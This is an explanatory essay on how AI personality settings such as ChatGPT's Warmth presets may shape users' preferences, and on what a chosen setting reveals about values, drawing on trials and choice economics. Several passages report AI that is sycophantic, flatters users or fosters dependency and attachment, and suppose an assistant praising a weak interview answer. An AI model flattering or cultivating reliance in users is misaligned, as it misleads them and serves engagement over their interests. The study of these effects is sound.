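If Ruth sets warmth to More and uses ChatGPT for a year, she may end up wanting warmth from any assistant. This could happen in four ways. She could grow used to warm replies, or like them more because she chose them. She could base her idea of a normal amount of warmth on a number she sees early on. Or she could start judging all help in the terms the menu uses.

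For AI settings, the evidence is strongest for exposure, which researchers have tested in large randomized trials. It is weaker for having chosen and weaker still for first numbers, because most of those experiments involved art prints, holidays or consumer goods. It is weakest for vocabulary, which is supported mainly by a philosophical argument.

### Exposure

The most direct evidence comes from a four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Every weekday, each participant talked for five to ten minutes with an AI whose relationship-seeking behavior was set at a fixed level. At the highest levels the AI joked, described feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the lowest it was cold and formal.

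The researchers set the level with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as it processed text. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 left the model unchanged. They didn't use written instructions, which are simpler, because users can undo them by asking for a different style. When they simulated such requests, models following written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while steered models barely changed.

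Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or UK politics, and gave half of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. The table compares the two relationship-seeking levels (0.5 and 1) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1).

| Measure | Difference made by relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
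| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

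Participants couldn't choose or change their level. This lets Kirk and colleagues attribute the differences to the AI, but it also makes the trial unlike a customization menu. A participant who found the AI cloying had to put up with it for a month, whereas Ruth could switch to Less the same afternoon.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less, as some gamblers do.

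In the first session, people found relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth this difference in liking had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to relationship-avoiding AI. If Ruth kept the setting on Less for a month, she might like it better than she did on the first day.

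Testing ChatGPT's presets for ten minutes could mislead a user, because she will notice how pleasant each one is long before she can tell which one helps. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 paper, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

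Signs of wanting grew while liking faded. Participants' sadness at the end of each week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. But most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something was ending. Before leaving, 44 per cent used their own time to say goodbye to the AI, with no significant difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI.

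The intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence, because Kirk and colleagues measured it before the trial as well as after. They also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had one session with the AI and answered the same question about a month later. The AI's level of relationship-seeking made no significant difference in that trial. The change seems to require repeated use, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

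The effects on attachment and future intentions peaked at the moderate level, 0.5, and were weaker at 1. People may find an AI off-putting if it gushes or claims a life of its own. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28 on the same scale. If so, a default could already be fairly close to the level with the strongest effects, and turning warmth up to the maximum could weaken them.

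Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trends over the month. For 23 per cent of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case for every 23 people who used it instead of relationship-avoiding AI. Some of these cases are very mild, because the researchers used only the direction of each trend. They would include someone who enjoyed the conversations slightly less each week and felt a little sadder at the end.

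Relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood a little after each conversation, but after a month it had made no measurable difference to their health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave study of people who use the companion service Character.AI, reports that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The two findings are compatible. People who were already seeing less of their friends may have been more likely to keep using the service, which would produce the second result even if the AI did no harm. The first study's ten minutes a day for a month may also have been too little to displace much human contact.

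The trial supports weaker conclusions about a Warmth control than about relationship-seeking AI. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so participants may have been responding partly to an AI that agreed with them. OpenAI's More setting is presumably much milder than an AI that claims a personal history. Each participant used only one level and didn't compare warm and neutral replies blind at the end. The question about future companionship was about AI in general. Participants in the four-week trial answered it on the last day, so it's unclear how long the change lasted.

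What people talk about may matter as much as the AI's tone. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, discussing emotional matters raised the intention to seek companionship by 7.5 points, more than relationship-seeking did. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a 28-day study run with OpenAI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT every day, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. If Ruth tells ChatGPT about her nerves every evening, the habit could change her more than switching the setting from Default to More.

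In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared both among people who had initially preferred an AI and among those who had preferred a human.

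Most of that gap seems to come from the human conversations. Judging by the group sizes, about 68 per cent of the people who talked to an AI had asked for one at the start, and the conversation raised the share who wanted an AI by only about 2 points. Among those who talked to a person, that share fell from about 62 to 45.5 per cent. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the later question was about a future experience and a human stranger, but talking to a stranger for five minutes probably changed more minds than talking to an AI for the same time.

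### Having chosen

Ruth may also come to like a preset more because she picked it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm had 225 students rate eight products, including a toaster and a desk lamp, from 1 to 8. Most then chose between two of them as payment and rated everything again.

When students had first rated the two products similarly, the chosen one's rating rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one's fell by 0.66. These figures are for students who read no further information about the products, and Brehm adjusted them for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle. Students who received a product as a gift rated it no higher afterwards. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something good and ease the discomfort by deciding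 it wasn't so good after all.

Psychologists repeated this free-choice experiment for decades, usually with the same result. In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that it could come out this way even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose Ruth's true liking is 7 out of 10 for the Candid preset and 5 for Friendly, but her ratings vary by a point or so from day to day. On Monday she happens to give both a 6. When she has to choose, she picks Candid, because she does like it more. On Tuesday she rates them again, and this time she gives the ratings that match her true liking, 7 and 5. Researchers measure the result as

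spread = change in the chosen option's rating − change in the rejected option's rating

which here is (7 − 6) − (5 − 6) = 2. It looks as if choosing Candid made her like it more and Friendly less, but her tastes were the same throughout.

Brehm's analysis had a related problem. It left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, and their choices suggest that their first ratings were inaccurate. Brehm reported that leaving them out couldn't account for the main results.

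Chen and Risen offered a mathematical proof that stable tastes always produce a positive spread on average, as long as tastes guide both ratings and choices and the ratings are imperfect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is not always true. When someone rates two items far apart, random error has often exaggerated the gap, so the second ratings tend to be closer together. Ratings of 8 and 5 might become 7.5 and 5.5. If the person chose the first item, the spread is (7.5 − 8) − (5.5 − 5) = −1, again with no change in taste.

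The proof does hold when the first ratings are identical, as Ruth's were. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated that case with artificial participants whose tastes never changed, and the usual spread between chosen and rejected options still appeared. The older experiments therefore can't show how much, if at all, choosing changes people's preferences.

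Chen and Risen's experiments suggest a fairer test. Students ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, then did the second ranking. The other half made the choice after the second ranking. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, so any spread in the second group must come from tastes the students already had.

| Experiment | Spread when students chose before re-ranking | Spread when they chose after re-ranking |
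|---|---|---|
| 80 students, many choices and one poster as a prize | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks |
| 100 students, who expected to get the print they chose | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks |

In the first experiment, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In the second, choosing appeared to double the spread, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Another solution is to make people believe they are choosing when they aren't. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot and colleagues had people make "blind" choices between holiday destinations. The experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance, so people's existing tastes couldn't affect them. Afterwards, people rated the destination they thought they had chosen more highly than before, but not when a computer had openly made the choice. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect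 the choices we make* describes a later experiment, with only 39 participants, in which people still rated the destinations they had chosen more highly three years later.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of experiments that avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. But the effect may not extend to every kind of decision. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered experiment with real payments that in effect randomized which lotteries people first chose. People showed no sign of favouring those lotteries later.

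The effect should be clearest when Ruth likes two presets about equally, because an easy choice leaves her little to justify. If she narrowly picks Candid over Professional, she could come to mildly prefer it. The effect probably wouldn't make her fond of a preset she disliked.

Researchers could run the same test with presets, where the flaw that Chen and Risen found might matter less. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a reply by Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski, who showed that the flaw matters less when people's choices are more random. Many users have no settled view about tone, so they may choose a preset almost at random.

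People can also come to prefer an option they never picked. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, many explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

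In a 2014 follow-up, people who saw the same pairs of faces again were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected if they had been led to think they preferred it. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey. Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, and others also gave arguments for them. A week later, attitudes had shifted in both groups, but considerably more among those who had given arguments.

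Something similar could happen with a customization menu without any trickery. Suppose Ruth picks More and an update then changes what More does. If she doesn't notice, she may assume the new tone is the one she asked for and find reasons to like it, especially if a friend asks why she uses it. This is an extrapolation from studies of faces and survey answers. It is most likely to apply to users with weak preferences, since someone who cares a lot about tone would probably notice the change.

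There is less evidence on how having chosen an AI affects what people think of it. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. But those who asked for an AI already thought better of AI, and that opinion, rather than the choice, may explain their ratings. Chen and Risen found the same problem in Brehm's experiment.

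Customizing an AI may also make people feel that it belongs to them. Many of the 169 customizers surveyed by Skjuve and colleagues described a sense of ownership, and some felt that customizing had brought them closer to the AI. However, one question asked how customizing had affected their relationship with the AI, and that wording encourages people to report an effect. Skjuve and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues, in which people who customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it made mistakes.

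People might keep a bad setting because they forgive the mistakes it causes. If Ruth's assistant praises a weak interview answer, she may excuse the mistake because she set the assistant up herself, and never suspect that the setting caused it. Brehm's students didn't value a product more just because they owned it, so the work of customizing may matter more than ownership alone.

### First numbers

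In 2003 the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of six products, then named the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about three times as much as those whose numbers were in the bottom fifth. For a cordless keyboard, the averages were about $56 and $16.

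Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, meaning that an irrelevant number affects where people start, and their later judgements are consistent with that starting point. In other experiments, they asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The first number people saw still influenced their answers after they had seen other numbers.

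Later results were weaker. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little or no effect of arbitrary numbers on what people would pay for ordinary goods or lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect overall. The effect is probably real in some settings, but the threefold difference isn't typical.

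ChatGPT's Warmth menu has no numbers, so the finding applies more naturally to a control that does. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues describe one from the film *Interstellar* at the start of their slider study. An astronaut asks his robot for its honesty setting, hears that it is 90 per cent, and accepts it. Suppose the robot had said 60 and he had accepted that too. He might then ask for 70 before a mission briefing and 50 at dinner. Each change would make sense, but he would still be adjusting from a level that came from whoever set up the robot.

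Using an assistant should help people correct a bad starting number, since Ruth can tell whether its replies are too warm without knowing the setting. The correction may not be complete, because the first number still affected people in the original noise experiments even though they had heard a sample before naming a price. To test this, a researcher could give users the same assistant but label its current warmth 30 for half of them and 70 for the rest, then let them adjust it. If the users who saw 70 gave a neutral reply a higher number, that would show only that they read the scale differently. If they also ended up with warmer replies, and still preferred them in a blind comparison months later, the first number would have had a lasting effect on what they wanted.

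### Vocabulary

A menu also gives Ruth words for what she wants. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits, and who cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. They probably put steps first because the count was clearer than anything else they cared about, not because they had decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

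Nguyen's argument can be set out in five premises:

1. People's values are often rich and subtle, or still taking shape.
2. Institutions offer explicit versions of those values. The versions are usually simplified, because an institution needs something it can measure and apply to many people in the same way.
3. The simple versions are attractive. They give clear feedback, motivate people and are easy to justify to others.
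4. People may therefore let a simple version, exactly as the institution supplies it, dominate their reasoning in some part of life.
5. Someone who does this stops adjusting the value to their own personality and circumstances.

Nguyen concludes that value capture has a downside even when people choose it knowingly and benefit from it. The couple may have wanted the Fitbits to make them walk more, and the Fitbits may have worked.

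The strongest evidence in Nguyen's paper comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants used to compare schools with different missions, so they had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. Some had practical reasons, because employers also looked at the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about rank itself.

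A warmth control only partly fits Nguyen's argument about value capture. Ruth's idea of good support is rich, and she would want a different balance of encouragement and frankness on the morning of the interview than at other times. The control reduces some of this to a single warmth setting with the same three positions for every user. Value capture is still possible without a number, since Nguyen says the simple version of a value is "typically" simplified, standardized or quantified.

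The missing score matters more for the third premise. A Fitbit shows its owner every evening how well she has done. Once Ruth has selected More, she has no target to reach and no result to compare with a friend's, so the control has little of the pull that Nguyen describes. An assistant that gave her a daily "support score" would be much closer to a Fitbit.

The fourth premise is also doubtful, because Ruth probably won't decide that warmth is all that matters in an adviser. But Nguyen describes a subtler form, application capture, in which people describe their values as before but use a simple measure to decide whether they have met them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging every article by its citations. Ruth could keep saying that she wants good support, but come to judge each reply, and eventually each friend, by how warm they sound.

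Nguyen doesn't count it as capture when people use a simple measure but keep checking it against what they really care about. If Ruth tries More for two weeks, asks herself whether she is rehearsing better, and changes the setting if she isn't, she is using the control for her own purposes. ChatGPT's menu makes it easy to change the setting but doesn't prompt her to check whether it is helping.

The menu's words could also enrich Ruth's thinking. Before she saw Warmth and Candid listed separately, she may have assumed that kind people go easy on others and honest people are harsh. The two separate items could suggest to her that someone can be both kind and honest. Nguyen objects to values that people adopt without adapting them, and a new distinction can help Ruth work out what she values.

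The evidence for this route is weaker than the evidence for first numbers because the law school study concerned rankings, and no experiment here varies the words on an AI menu. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same control, labelled Warmth for one and Softness for the other. After a few months, both groups would say what makes a good adviser and choose between two unlabelled pieces of feedback from a human tutor, one gentle and one blunt. If the Softness group chose the blunt feedback more often despite both groups having used identical settings, the label would be the most likely cause.

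## What a chosen setting shows about a person's values

Suppose Ruth finally changes Warmth to More. Someone who saw her settings page might conclude that she prefers warm replies, and therefore that she values warmth in an adviser. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. Inferring a value from that preference is a further step. The observer must also first assume that Ruth chose the setting, which is easy to overlook because the page shows which option is on but not how it was set.

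| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| From "Her setting is More" to "She chose More" | Ruth selected More herself, or knew it was on and kept it |
| From "She chose More" to "She prefers More" | She knew roughly what each option does, chose the one she ranked highest, would have chosen it however the menu presented the options, and hasn't changed her mind since |
| From "She prefers More" to "She values warmth" | She wants warmth for itself and not for something it brings her, and she thinks it is a good thing to want |

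Any of these steps can fail on its own. When OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset, its former users were left with a setting they hadn't chosen. TechRadar's reviewer gave a cynical assistant extra warmth because he was curious how it would sound, not because he ranked that setting above the others. Ruth may prefer the More setting only because it calms her before an interview, in which case she would give it up for anything that calmed her better.

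Most of the theory about these steps comes from economics, and its data come from choices about pensions, coffee mugs and snacks rather than AI settings. The arithmetic also applies to a settings menu because it doesn't depend on what people are choosing. Its assumptions may not hold there, so they need to be checked again for AI.

### When inconsistent choices make sense

Economists often test whether choices reveal a preference by checking whether they are consistent with one another. One of the least demanding tests is Chernoff's condition. If Ruth picks More over Default on a short menu, she shouldn't pick Default from a longer menu that still includes More. This is the regularity rule from the decoy experiments, applied to one person. Someone who breaks it seems to have no fixed ranking of the options for her choices to reveal.

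The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a person may be reasonable to change her choice between two options when a third is added. In one of his examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell the story with coffee and marijuana, and point out that the guest cares what sort of person she is having coffee with. The extra offer gives her evidence about that. They also describe an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a diner orders fish instead of steak, hears that the restaurant also has snails and frog's legs, and changes his order to steak. He prefers steak if the kitchen is good, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs.

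Something similar could happen with an assistant whose menu offers only Default and More. Suppose Ruth picks More, and the company later adds a Devoted option, which makes the assistant say it misses her between conversations. Ruth doesn't want Devoted, but she switches to Default because she now knows that the company is willing to sell affection. She suspects that More is a weaker version of the same thing, meant to keep her talking. Her choices violate Chernoff's condition, even though she has wanted encouragement from a source with no reason to flatter her all along.

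A compromise effect would instead have pushed her toward More, since adding Devoted makes it the middle option. Among thousands of users, the two influences could roughly cancel out. The share of users choosing More would then hardly change, and the company might conclude that nobody had reacted to Devoted.

People sometimes respond to a menu without learning anything from it. In another of Sen's examples, a guest takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two, because it is rude to take the last one. Ruth might do the same at work if her team shared a monthly allowance of slow, careful answers. She would use one while several remained, but leave the last for a colleague. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this case from the tea example because nobody can state the guest's rule without mentioning what else is on the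 tray. The difference matters to a designer because explaining what the More setting was built to do might stop Ruth from caring whether Devoted was on the list, but explaining the careful answers would not persuade her to take the last one.

An analyst can make these choices consistent again by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different things. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to do this in general, but they don't think it answers Sen's argument. The analyst has to know what the person cares about to decide which options to split. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Working out Ruth's values from her settings therefore takes some prior knowledge of those values.

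Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives two more reasons to be careful about inferring values from a setting. People may care how a choice is made, including who makes it. Ruth might enjoy a warm assistant if it came that way, but feel silly asking a machine to be nicer to her. People also sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. If a sign-up screen won't continue until Ruth picks a level of warmth, she will pick one whether or not she has a view.

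### Rankings that hold under every frame

Another response to conflicting choices is to rely only on the parts that don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start by separating the options from the frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that shouldn't matter to which option is better for the chooser. (They call it an ancillary condition.) They then rank one option above another only under a very strict condition:

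x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

"Never" covers every menu that contains both options, under every frame, including every default. If Ruth chooses y over x even once, the pair has no ranking.

The rule is attractive partly because it never overrules Ruth's choices. An option she would choose from a menu can't rank below anything else on that menu. And however erratic her choices are, the rankings can't form a circle, with Friendly above Candid, Candid above Efficient and Efficient above Friendly. A circle would mean she never chooses any of the three when all are available, but she has to choose one.

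When defaults strongly affect what people choose, the rule can rank few pairs of options. ChatGPT's seven presets make 21 pairs. Suppose Ruth would switch from Cynical or Quirky to any of the other five, but otherwise keeps whichever preset she starts with. The rule then ranks each of the five above both Cynical and Quirky, which gives 10 rankings. It cannot rank the other 11 pairs, because she would choose either member of the pair if it came preselected. If she would keep even Cynical and Quirky when they were the default, the rule could not rank any of the 21 pairs. Bernheim and Rangel accept this and advise living "with whatever ambiguity remains".

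Choices can also conflict when the number of options changes. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. He may have been better off with nothing, or he may have been better off with strawberry but overwhelmed by the choice. His choices fit both readings, so the rule doesn't rank buying the jam against buying nothing. It also wouldn't rank Candid against Default for someone who likes Candid better than any other single preset but stays on Default when she sees all seven.

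What counts as a frame is partly a matter of judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. If a planner has to give Ruth a red or a green car, it makes sense to ask which she would choose, because the car's colour is the same whoever chooses it. The same is true of the warmth of a reply. But the option preselected on Ruth's screen is part of how she chooses, and it no longer applies when an agent fills in the settings for her. By this test, the default is a frame, while warmth is part of the option. If every detail of the situation counted as part of the option, each option would appear in only one situation, so Ruth's choices could never conflict and would be no guide to any other decision.

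An analyst can get more rankings by discarding choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate people, for example the settings of anyone who clicked through the sign-up screen in under a second. Because the rule depends on the word "never", discarding a choice can add rankings but can't remove any. She can therefore make the answer more decisive by discarding more choices, even for bad reasons. Bernheim and Rangel want the reasons stated openly and, where possible, based on objective criteria.

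When a person's choices conflict, it can be hard to say which one to discard. Suppose Ruth is choosing the tone for her last practice session. She picks Candid a week ahead, then Friendly an hour before the session. One could argue that the earlier choice is the better guide because she made it calmly, or that only someone with an hour to go appreciates the value of encouragement. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a conflict of the same form and conclude that choices alone can't settle it.

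Their rule also doesn't identify a person's values, and they don't intend it to. They define her welfare by what she chooses, without any claim about the objectives behind her choices. Bernheim later defended this by arguing that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both have serious conceptual problems. In Ruth's case, the rule could establish at most that she would always pick More over Less.

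### Comparing two defaults

In practice a company usually sees each user under only one default, so it can't tell who would have chosen differently under another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, get round this by comparing groups. Their main result is for two options and two frames, so imagine a Warmth control with only Less and More. A random half of new users start on Less and the other half on More. In the first group 20 per cent end up on More, and in the second 70 per cent do. (These figures are invented.)

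Suppose there are three types of user.

| Type of user | Ends up on, starting from Less | Ends up on, starting from More |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks More | More | More |
| Always picks Less | Less | Less |
| Keeps the default | Less | More |

Among people who start on Less, only those who always pick More end up there, so they make up 20 per cent of users. Among people who start on More, only those who always pick Less end up on Less, so they make up 30 per cent. The remaining 50 per cent keep the default. Half of all users are therefore consistent choosers, who pick the same option whichever default they get, and 20 out of every 50 of them, or 40 per cent, prefer More. In general, if L is the share on More when Less is the default, and M is the share on More when More is the default,

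share of users who are consistent = L + (1 − M)

share of consistent choosers who prefer More = L ÷ (L + 1 − M).

The method works without identifying which individuals are consistent choosers. Most people whose setting the default didn't decide prefer Less. But a company that had always made More the default would see 70 per cent of its users on More and might well report that people like warmth.

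The figures only loosely limit the share of all users who prefer More. That share is 20 per cent if none of the people who keep the default would rather have More, and 70 per cent if all of them would. Goldin and Reck prove that the true share lies between the two observed shares.

The proof rests on four assumptions. The easiest to meet is that defaults are assigned at random. Another is that the default does not change what people prefer. That is reasonable on the day they sign up, but if a year of warm replies gives people a taste for warmth, the default has changed the preferences the method is meant to measure. OpenAI would do better to count settings after a few days than after a year.

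The method also assumes that consistent choosers prefer what they choose. This fails when people make the same mistake under every default. In Goldin and Reck's example, people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Someone who gives too much weight to the present will take the smaller payment whichever is the default, and the method will count this as a genuine preference. New users of an assistant could make a similar mistake if they judge warm replies by how pleasant they are. Many of those who pick More at sign-up whatever the default could be wrong about what suits them, and comparing defaults would not reveal the mistake.

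Finally, the estimate holds only if nobody chooses a setting because it is not the default. Suppose 5 per cent of users distrust OpenAI's defaults so much that they always choose the opposite. They would be among the 20 per cent on More in the first group, where Less is the default, and among the 30 per cent on Less in the second, where More is. Only 15 per cent of users would then always pick More and 25 per cent always pick Less, so the share of consistent choosers who prefer More would fall slightly, from 40 to 37.5 per cent. But if we can't limit how many users react against the default, that share could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent, and the share of all users who prefer More could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent.

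The method also doesn't account for why people keep a default. Someone who leaves the control alone because she trusts OpenAI's judgement is following a sensible rule, like the diner who trusts a kitchen because it serves frog's legs. The method still groups her with people who never noticed the control.

### Narrowing the range

People who keep the default may have different tastes from everyone else, so the 40 per cent figure may not hold for all users. Goldin and Reck give two reasons why. A characteristic such as education could affect both what people prefer and how easily a default sways them. People are also more likely to override a default when the choice matters a lot to them. If users who dislike warmth find it unbearable, while those who like it are only mildly pleased by it, the first group will change the setting and the second will leave it alone. Warmth would then look less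 popular among consistent choosers than it is among all users.

Goldin and Reck found a gap of this kind in data on a workplace pension. A large majority of the consistent choosers preferred to join. The employees swayed by the default were even more likely to prefer joining, so counting only the consistent choosers would understate the plan's popularity. This finding is limited to pensions, and the gap could run in either direction for an AI's warmth setting.

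Comparing people who are alike in ways the company can observe can narrow the range. Suppose half of all users open the assistant daily and half only occasionally. The invented figures below average to the same 20 and 70 per cent.

| Users | On More when Less is the default | On More when More is the default | Consistent choosers | Consistent choosers who prefer More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 30% | 50% | 80% | 37.5% |
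| Occasional | 10% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 20% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Daily users make up four-fifths of the consistent choosers but only half of all users, so the 40 per cent figure gives their tastes too much weight. Weighting each group by its share of all users raises the estimate of those who prefer More to about 44 per cent. This estimate is better only if, within each group, users who keep the default have the same tastes as those who don't. That assumption becomes more plausible the more a company knows about its users, but the company can't confirm it from the settings alone.

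Goldin and Reck's other approach is to change how many people follow the default without changing what they want. They call anything that does this a decision quality instrument, and suggest time pressure as an example. For a chatbot, a better instrument might be a neutral question under the first reply, asking whether the user wants to keep the current tone. Suppose this question is shown to a random set of users, and 35 per cent of them choose More when Less is the default, while 60 per cent have More when it is the default. Consistent choosers then make up 75 per cent of these users, and the possible share of all users who prefer More narrows from 20–70 per cent to 35–60 per cent.

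The question also gives some information about the users who became consistent when asked. The share who always pick More has risen from 20 to 35 per cent of users, and the share who always pick Less from 30 to 40. That makes 25 per cent of users newly consistent, and 60 per cent of them prefer More. If the remaining 25 per cent have similar tastes, half of all users prefer More. This is a guess, since people who ignore a direct question may differ from people who answer it. The question's wording also matters, because "Would you like me to be friendlier?" would push people towards More.

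### Whether there is a preference to find

All of this assumes that people who keep the default do prefer one option, and that the default hides which. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticize economists who treat a choice as a mistake if it depends on how the options are framed, then try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistake. They call this preference purification, and in their view it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

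One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one valuation is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another example, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Again the choices conflict, and it isn't obvious which one is the error.

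Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment. Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and what it would do to his health, but he can't work out which option is better overall unless something determines how much pleasure is worth how much health. He still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. If they are right, perfect reasoning wouldn't stop the display from influencing his choices, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

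Ruth's choice has the same structure. Even if she knew every effect of warm replies, she would still have to weigh encouragement against directness. If nothing she believes or feels settles how much weight each should get, she could reasonably keep whatever the default was. On this view, "prefers More" may be neither true nor false for some users who keep the default, and no amount of data would narrow the range from 20 to 70 per cent to a single figure. Goldin and Reck allow for this position, writing that anyone who thinks such people lack meaningful preferences can stop at the result for consistent choosers.

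The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges. That is good evidence that he values health more than sweets, and that choosing the cake was therefore a mistake by his own standards. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that regret depends on the situation too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in a mirror, but he might have regretted having to settle for fruit when he was in the cafeteria, hungry and short of money. An economist who treats Joe's view at the mirror as his real one is assuming what they set out to prove.

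A less ambitious form of purification is to work out what Ruth would prefer if her attitudes were coherent, without assuming that any process in her head produces the answer. This avoids the implausible psychology. But there may be several ways to make her attitudes coherent, some ranking More first and others Less, and coherence alone is no reason to choose one over another.

The criticism is much weaker where one option is worse by a standard the chooser clearly accepts. Infante and colleagues themselves give the example of households that buy the same energy on a needlessly expensive tariff, where it seems safe to say they would prefer to pay less. Some settings are similar. If More made ChatGPT give wrong dates and Ruth didn't know, choosing it would be a mistake on almost any view. Her choice between encouragement and bluntness is more like the choice between cake and fruit, where neither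 option is clearly worse by a standard she accepts.

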